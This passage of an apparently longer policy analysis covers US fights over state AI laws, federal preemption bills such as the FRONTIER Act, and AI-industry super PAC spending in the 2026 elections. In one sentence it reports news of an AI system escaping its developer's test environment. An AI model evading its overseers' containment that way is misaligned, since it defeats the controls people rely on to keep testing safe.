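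The support of the leading developers may matter more than that of the trade groups. Illinois passed its audit requirement over TechNet's objections, but with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour. Legislators may need those companies' consent before imposing a serious duty on them, or the companies may endorse bills they expect to pass anyway to influence the details. A release rule that both companies opposed would be a better test, but neither SB 53 nor SB 315 contained one.

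Release rules failed in 2024, when the companies were far smaller, so their later growth can't explain that defeat. Audit requirements failed in California in 2025 but passed in Illinois in 2026, after the companies had become much richer. These outcomes don't fit well with the idea that the industry wins more as it grows.

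## How far has the campaign to override state AI laws got?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, although parts of the industry had sought one for almost two years. The campaign lost twice in 2025. Its supporters in Congress then scaled back their proposal from a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to a narrow bill whose Democratic co-author now wants to leave stricter state laws in force.

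### The ten-year moratorium

According to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), technology companies have complained about a "patchwork" of state laws since California voters adopted a privacy law in 2020. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption. In March 2025, companies took the complaint to the White House, which had invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed that developers get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government, and argued that burdensome state rules would help China. Google asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked for government testing of models, tighter chip export controls and more electricity, but not for preemption.

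Two months later, House Republicans added a moratorium to the budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decisions, and the bill contained no federal rules to replace them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, later called it "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He said he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. He had reason to play down a defeat, but if his account is accurate, the supporters hadn't prepared for a fight in the Senate.

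The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states enforcing AI laws would lose funding. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later because she thought it still gave people too little protection. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

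The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Once the deal had collapsed, Cruz also voted to remove the provision, and few senators had any reason to go on record supporting a provision that was sure to fail. In September Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead", Butler reports.

### The defence bill

Republicans tried again in November to stop states enforcing their AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. President Trump also publicly called for a single federal standard.

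The defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its sponsors needed Democratic votes, which they had not needed for the budget bill. *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws* (Miller, 2025) reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, objected to blocking state laws before Congress had written its own. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who works on AI policy, was open to preemption but told a conference on 3 December that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the provision "was not going to get in". Republican leaders left the provision out of the bill.

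### Why a rich coalition lost twice

Butler says AI companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees in 2025. Their opponents had less money but held many public offices.

State officials were the hardest opponents to dismiss. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and in June 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop it. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed the second attempt. Preemption would have taken power from all of them, whatever they thought of AI. In Wilson's terms, this made the contest interest-group politics, because an organised side stood to lose something definite.

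Child-safety groups feared that the moratorium would cancel state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians and record companies wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. This helps explain why a Tennessee senator led the effort to remove the moratorium. The recording industry also had its own well-paid lobbyists.

Populist conservatives, including Senator Josh Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, distrusted the technology companies and saw the moratorium as a favour to them. Their votes mattered because the House had passed the budget bill by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the bill. The provision lost support as more people noticed it, which fits the pattern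 Culpepper describes.

The companies weren't united either. Amodei publicly called a ten-year moratorium too blunt, and Anthropic opposed it.

These defeats are good evidence that the industry could not get a broad ban on state laws through Congress, but weaker evidence that it could not block a law slowing AI development. Preemption requires Congress to act, so opponents need only stop one bill. On a slowdown, the industry would be the side trying to stop a bill, and it may be strong enough to do that even if it is too weak to pass its own.

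### Using the president's powers

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, soon after the second defeat. He ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that isn't needed to build networks. This revived Cruz's funding threat without a vote in Congress.

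The order also called for a proposal for a federal law that would spare state rules on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. Child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium, so the child-safety exception looks like a response to them.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. By late November 2026 it had won no such ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the administration's effort as stalled in the courts as early as June. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any judge had ruled on the suits against it, which gave the administration and xAI much of what they wanted.

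Political pressure produced a clearer result in Utah. In February 2026, the White House told the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Other issues may have decided the primary, but he won it despite having opposed the White House on AI.

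The administration published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, praised the framework that day for recognising the urgency of American leadership in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, joined the campaign on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under the statement, federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted, even though Congress never expressly said so (implied preemption). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The commission's view could influence judges, but they wouldn't have to follow it.

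### The offer of federal rules

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first major version of the preemption proposal with a Democratic co-author, and the first to combine preemption with substantial federal duties.

The draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happened after a company deployed a model. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, report the risks of new models, and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These federal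 duties would have expired with the ban unless Congress renewed them.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's home state criticised her over the draft. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the ban in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was broad enough to make it harmful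 overall.

Trahan said within a week of the draft's release that she was open to changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). The sponsors later split up the draft and introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places the heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each of these companies would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

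*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) uses an unusual definition of "acceptable," which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The definition sets no fixed limit on the risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding that the danger remained. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison. No enacted state law on frontier models gives an official a comparable power.

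But this would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but it might also prevent a useful response to a danger that didn't fit the definition.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

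- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification
- incident reporting

Under the federal bill, states could still pass general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and control their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The word "new" is unclear. A company could argue that it covers any duty missing from the bill, while a state could argue that it spares laws already in force.

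The preemption in H.R. 9925 as introduced is narrower than it was in June, but it would last until Congress repealed it. Reports often mistakenly attribute the draft's three-year limit to this bill. At a panel in December, Fiefia complained about a three-year ban in what Keith calls the Frontier AI Act, and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

It is also unclear whether the bill would stop a state from passing a release rule like the one in SB 1047. The section on audits mentions approvals required for development, so it appears to cover a state licence to train or release a model. But a court-enforced ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models isn't obviously a disclosure, audit or reporting duty. Developers would surely argue that the bill covers such a ban, and a judge would have to decide.

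Some of the June draft's critics welcomed the new bill. Nat Purser, who had raised concerns about the draft, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

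### The November rewrite

Eleven other bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee over the summer. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and said the package's bills could go to the House floor together in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two committees in July and had seen no further action by that autumn.

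Democrats then won both chambers. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version with floor preemption, meaning federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. She also wants more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not yet released the full text.

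The year-end defence bill didn't provide another route to overriding state AI laws. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add limits on chip exports to it instead. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill he dislikes. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, while Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

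### How the terms changed

| Proposal | Who put it forward | State laws affected | Federal duties in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions, March 2025 | OpenAI, Google | Frontier-model rules; OpenAI objected to burdensome state laws generally | Voluntary cooperation, in OpenAI's proposal | House Republicans proposed a moratorium |
| Budget bill, mid-2025 | House Republicans, Cruz | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
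| Defence bill, late 2025 | Republican leaders, Trump | Enforcement of state AI laws | None agreed | Leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Trump | "Onerous" AI laws | None binding on developers | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
| Framework, March 2026 | White House | Laws that conflict with a national standard | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Congress passed no law |
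| Draft, June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety plans, audits | Sponsors narrowed it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | New duties in three areas, with no time limit | Audits, verification, emergency orders | In committee |
| Rewrite, November 2026 | Trahan | Weaker laws only | Expanded reporting and audits | Outline only |

After the first defeat, supporters mostly tried to attach the same proposal to another bill. After the second, Obernolte made a more important change: he accepted binding duties in exchange for preemption. But these offers came mostly from legislators, and some industry groups opposed the June draft, so the table doesn't show that the companies themselves were willing to accept that trade.

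The change had other causes besides the defeats. Bullock describes a marked shift in Washington after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. By June, Trump had signed an order asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to that week's news of an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The industry earned far more in 2026 than in 2025, but the preemption on offer became narrower and the federal duties heavier.

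### The industry's case

The strongest practical argument for preemption is that states can impose conflicting duties. Schruers gives the example of online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. States could also define an AI product differently, so a company would have to work out in each state whether a law applied. He said at the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and asked for one harmonised national approach.

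His example concerns online services, though, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are much more alike. New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports, for example, but a developer can comply with both, at the price of some extra burden, by meeting the shorter one.

The argument about small firms has a similar weakness. It has little bearing on the frontier laws, because most of their duties apply only to very large companies. It is a reasonable objection to broad laws on AI in hiring or lending. A start-up with ten employees would struggle to track the law in 50 states, and Schruers warns that small businesses might withdraw services from some states.

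The argument for preemption is urgent because of competition with China. If state rules slowed American developers while Chinese developers carried on, the United States could lose its lead and gain little safety. A federal rule that caused the same delay would carry the same risk, so the argument supports preemption only if the national standard would be less strict than the state laws, or would cost less to follow because there was only one.

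### Is preemption worth $600 billion?

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

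A rough calculation shows how much those assumptions have to deliver. Federal taxes take about 17% of national output, so the extra output needed is

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

US output should total roughly $370 trillion over the decade, so preemption would have to raise it by about 0.9% on average. If the effect grew steadily from zero, it would reach about 1.8% by 2035. If the government collected 25 cents of each extra dollar instead of 17, the average increase needed would be about 0.6%.

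That is a lot to expect from removing state laws. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI as a whole would add only about 1% to US output over ten years. His estimate is among the lowest and predates much more capable models. But even if AI raised output by 7% in a decade, as Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 for the world economy, preemption would have to account for about a quarter of the gain.

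The estimate also holds only if state laws hinder the businesses that use AI. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 12% became law. A rule that OpenAI must publish its safety framework doesn't directly affect a hospital buying a chatbot. Rules on how employers and lenders use AI could affect adoption more, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those to the states. So even if CCIA were right about the benefits of sweeping preemption, the bill before Congress would deliver only a small part of them.

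The calculation also leaves out the laws' benefits. If a state law slowed adoption but prevented a $1 billion cyberattack, the calculation would count only the cost of the slower adoption.

### The states' reply

Supporters of state laws say the states acted because Congress didn't. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress something to copy. The safety plans, incident reports and audits in the FRONTIER Act, for example, resemble duties that California, New York and Illinois had already enacted. This argument weakens once Congress has copied the states, but a permanent ban on state laws would prevent further experiments, and AI may present risks that nobody has yet written a rule for.

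Fiefia also accepts part of the industry's argument. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility in a similar way, though it would override the core of his Utah bill.

Butler disputes that the companies need protection from state laws, and says there is no evidence that they can't comply with existing laws or get state legislators to listen to them. California's legislators amended both SB 1047 and SB 53 to meet companies' objections, which strongly supports the second point.

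Trahan's floor would satisfy many state officials, but it would not resolve all of the industry's complaints. A company could still face 50 sets of rules if every state went beyond the federal minimum. It could also be hard to decide which state laws count as stricter. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but no audits, a judge could reach different answers by comparing the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

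At the December panel, Butler suggested that Congress instead match the strongest state protections in federal law. Judges could then set aside state rules that directly conflicted with federal ones. Companies would get most of the consistency they ask for, but the rules would be as strict as the strictest state's. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported Illinois's audits, might accept that more easily than TechNet, which opposed them.

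## Who paid for the AI super PACs, and what did they win in 2026?

While Congress argued about overriding state AI laws, two rival networks spent money on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future supports candidates who want a single, light federal standard to replace state AI laws. Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules, and it opposes overriding state laws. Most of the known money on both sides came from people and companies in the AI business, so this was partly a fight within the industry.

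### How Leading the Future works

The main committee collects money from donors and leaves the candidate advertising to other super PACs. Think Big supports and opposes Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the main committee sent each of them $5 million in December 2025 and again in February 2026. Axios reports that it sent each another $10 million in the second quarter. The split lets a Republican benefit from a committee that helps only Republicans, while the donors gain allies in Congress whichever party wins.

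The nonprofit Build American AI runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organising against stricter AI rules. In mid-October 2026 another super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. By 1 December Building the Future had spent $2.5 million, all of it on one Senate candidate. Transformer could list no donors by then because the available receipts ran only to 30 September, before the advertising started.

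In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were hiding which firms make their advertisements by each sending more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware companies. Both companies had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

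Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, punishing candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked and helping allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two strategists, used to be a Fairshake spokesman, according to HR NEWS (2026).

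The strategy relies on deterrence. No super PAC can defeat every legislator who votes for an AI bill, but defeating one or two may be enough to worry the rest. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so most voters had little reason to care how Congress regulated it, whereas AI was already making many of them angry. If Culpepper's argument about quiet politics is right, Fairshake's method should work much better for crypto than for AI.

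### Public First and the money that can't buy campaign ads

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 as a counterweight. It has a similar structure, in which Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and a third super PAC, also called Public First, is bipartisan. All three are tied to a nonprofit, Public First Action.

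Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Many reporters took this as money for election campaigns, including Birnbaum in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. But Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the earlier reports, which made the network look better funded for elections than it was.

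By September the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's restriction probably matters less than it seems. Under tax rules, campaigning for or against candidates can't be such a nonprofit's primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must stay below half of spending. If Anthropic's $40 million or so pays for staff and policy advertising, the nonprofit could in principle spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections. Transformer warns that the practical limit may be much lower.

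Policy advertising can also closely resemble campaigning. In one advertisement, Public First Action said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The group didn't tell anyone how to vote, so the advertisement may not count as political activity.

Most of the donors behind Public First's election spending remain unknown. Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of its super PACs, according to a July report, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). At about that time, the network's three super PACs had reported spending $20.8 million but raising only $9.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Part of that gap may be timing, because super PACs report campaign spending faster than donations. Even so, Public First's network, which wants AI companies to be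 more transparent, has named fewer of its election donors than Leading the Future's super PACs have.

### Meta and the Guardrails Alliance

Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections when state legislators were writing most of the AI laws. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta planned to put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a super PAC in California. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the American Technology Excellence Project as bipartisan and partly intended to counter state regulation of AI.

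Meta seems to have spent little of its planned $65 million in the first half of 2026. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), counted $1.9 million by 22 June, about 3% of the plan. It may well have missed some spending, because state campaign reports are scattered across many registers. But the difference is a good reason not to count an announced budget as money spent.

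The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives this figure in its summary of a TechCrunch report. Another summary of the same report says the group spent that much against each candidate.

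### Whose money was it?

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Venture capital fortune |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Venture capital fortune |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Probably OpenAI equity for the most part |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $0.5 million | Venture capital fortune |
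| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $0.1 million | Company funds |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | about $40 million | Company funds, barred from election use |
| Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | Probably Anthropic equity |
| Meta | Its own committees | $65 million planned | Company revenue |

According to FEC filings, four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the Leading the Future network's super PACs had reported raising by late November, or about 93%. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave 62% of the total.

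Andreessen and Horowitz were rich before the AI boom, so AI's growth gave them a stronger motive to spend but not the means. That doesn't fit well with the idea that AI revenue pays for AI's political defence. The Brockmans' donation is a better example of AI wealth funding politics, although Greg Brockman was also an early executive at the payments company Stripe. He and his wife gave in a personal capacity, according to Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026). OpenAI itself doesn't appear among the donors, but its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic did give company money, though a start-up's funds may come from investors as much as from customers.

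Andreessen and Horowitz gave about $116 million to political causes over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. So less than half of the two investors' giving went to Leading the Future. This is some evidence that their AI spending is part of a wider alliance with the Republican party. The network itself was less partisan, since about 35% of the money it spent supporting candidates was for Democrats.

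A few donors paid for nearly everything, as Olson would expect, but they weren't the largest companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would all benefit from lighter rules, but none is a named donor to Leading the Future. Some of them may have given anonymously to Build American AI.

Leading the Future also announced larger sums than its filings show. It said it raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million at the start of 2026. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million in its year-end FEC filing, and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the super PACs' combined cash at $49.6 million. The difference may be pledges or money held by the nonprofit. NOTUS reports that the main committee gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, but the committee reported spending only $11 million that year, $10 million of which went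 to Think Big and American Mission.

### Advertisements that rarely mention AI

American Mission's first advertisement supported Chris Gober, a Texas lawyer running in a Republican primary for Congress. It called him a "Trump conservative", and the closest it came to mentioning AI was a phrase about investment in American technology. In many races, Public First also advertised on subjects other than AI. Its network promoted Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, by quoting Trump's praise of her. An advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, said she had stood up to big pharmaceutical companies.

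Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, said the donors were "trying to be helpful in a campaign" rather than talking about their own issue. This makes sense if the aim is to elect a particular candidate, who can look up who paid. But a victory is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI policy, since many of them won't have known that AI was involved.

Public First was somewhat more willing to mention technology. It planned to promote Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts's support for limits on chip exports to China. Both causes are popular, and neither would stop an American company from training a larger model.

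### The fight over Alex Bores

The exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target in November 2025. Weigel reported that Bores was far from the front of a crowded field at the time and that the attack helped his campaign.

Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Its advertisements questioned his character and associates more than his law, the RAISE Act. They said that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022, and asked whether that was who should be shaping AI safety for children. Jobs and Democracy PAC responded with advertisements about the RAISE Act, presenting Bores as a computer engineer who had seen the dangers of unregulated AI.

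Estimates of the spending for Bores range from about $13 million to $15 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which leaves about $13 million for Bores after subtracting Think Big's share. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a UA.News article citing CNBC, gives about $15 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC alone. A separate super PAC, Dream NYC, had spent more than $1.7 million on him by June, and adding that to the lower estimate gives almost exactly the higher one. Dream NYC's largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

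Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by 39% to 35% on 23 June. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

Counting only the AI money, the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. But a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to HR NEWS. With Think Big's $8 million, that brought spending for Lasher or against Bores to at least $18 million, compared with no more than about $17 million for Bores, using the higher estimate and including Dream NYC. Lasher was also endorsed by Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. The margin was four points, so the $8 million of attacks could have decided the race, but so could Bloomberg's money or the endorsements.

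The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him well known as an opponent of the AI industry. In his concession speech, carried by WYSU (2026), he said that the "AI oligarchs" had tried to frighten people but found them ready to push back. A losing candidate has reason to say this, but he did rise from the middle of the field to within four points of an opponent backed by the party establishment, and he probably couldn't have raised $13 million for advertising if nobody had attacked him.

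### Illinois, the Carolinas and elsewhere

| Race | Network spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Bores. Public First: $13 million to $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| Texas 10th, Republican primary | Leading the Future: $0.75 million for Gober | Gober won outright |
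| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Won the primary, lost in November |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | Public First: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $0.9 million for Flint (R) | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $1.6 million for Scott Singer (R) and against a primary rival | Moskowitz won |
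| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |

In Illinois the network also spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman trying to return to Congress from the 2nd district. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes Bean's victory over several left-wing opponents but doesn't list Jackson among the winners.

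The margins make the early victories in Texas and North Carolina look less impressive. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* explains that Jessica Steinmann, who got $511,000 of support, and Gober were never in close races, because both won outright in Texas, which holds a run-off if nobody gets more than half the vote. Buckhout won her primary by five points, a closer but still comfortable margin. Flint won his by 30 points with Trump's endorsement. His opponent, Al Olszewski, said that he "got crushed" and blamed the outside money, but $877,000 of advertising is unlikely to account for a gap that wide.

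South Carolina was the network's most expensive failure. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and Senator Darline Graham should have been safe. As her lead disappeared, American Mission and Building the Future spent millions to support her. Published totals range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, largely because reporters counted on different dates. She got 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose platform included stronger protection for children online.

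One race is too little evidence for Carson's conclusion that being "pro-data center can't help you". Graham, Flint and Buckhout were all Republicans, and Democrats won across the country in November, including in Texas. The three might have lost by the same margin without any AI money. The Republicans Public First backed also did badly, while its Democrats did better.

### Why 41 out of 48 is a misleading score

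NDTV Profit reported shortly after the election that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so it would finish with 41 to 43 wins, a success rate of 85% to 90%, compared with 59% for Public First.

These rates mostly reflect which candidates each network chose. Suppose that a group supports 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and eight in difficult races, each with a 40% chance. Without any help from the group, one would expect

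40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 41.2

wins. The numbers are invented, but they show how a network could win 41 races out of 48 with money that had no effect at all. Leading the Future did support many candidates in safe seats, several of whom had little record on AI. Its Senate choices included Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, whom Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described as front-runners before their primaries.

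The network also did not treat all 48 as equally important. It spent $8.2 million on defeating Bores and $5.2 million on Graham, while the rest of its spending on federal candidates averaged about $500,000 a race. Public First's spending was even more concentrated, with nearly two thirds of it up to July going to the Bores race. A score that gives that race the same weight as a safe seat in Texas is a poor measure of what either network achieved.

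Leading the Future's most competitive candidates mostly lost in November, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But it would be unfair to judge the network only on these races, because in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. The network told TechCrunch that it considered primaries the better place to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy. Money could matter a good deal in such a primary if the candidates are close. The best evidence for this would be a group of narrow wins by candidates who had started behind, which the Texas and Montana races don't provide.

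### The retreat before November

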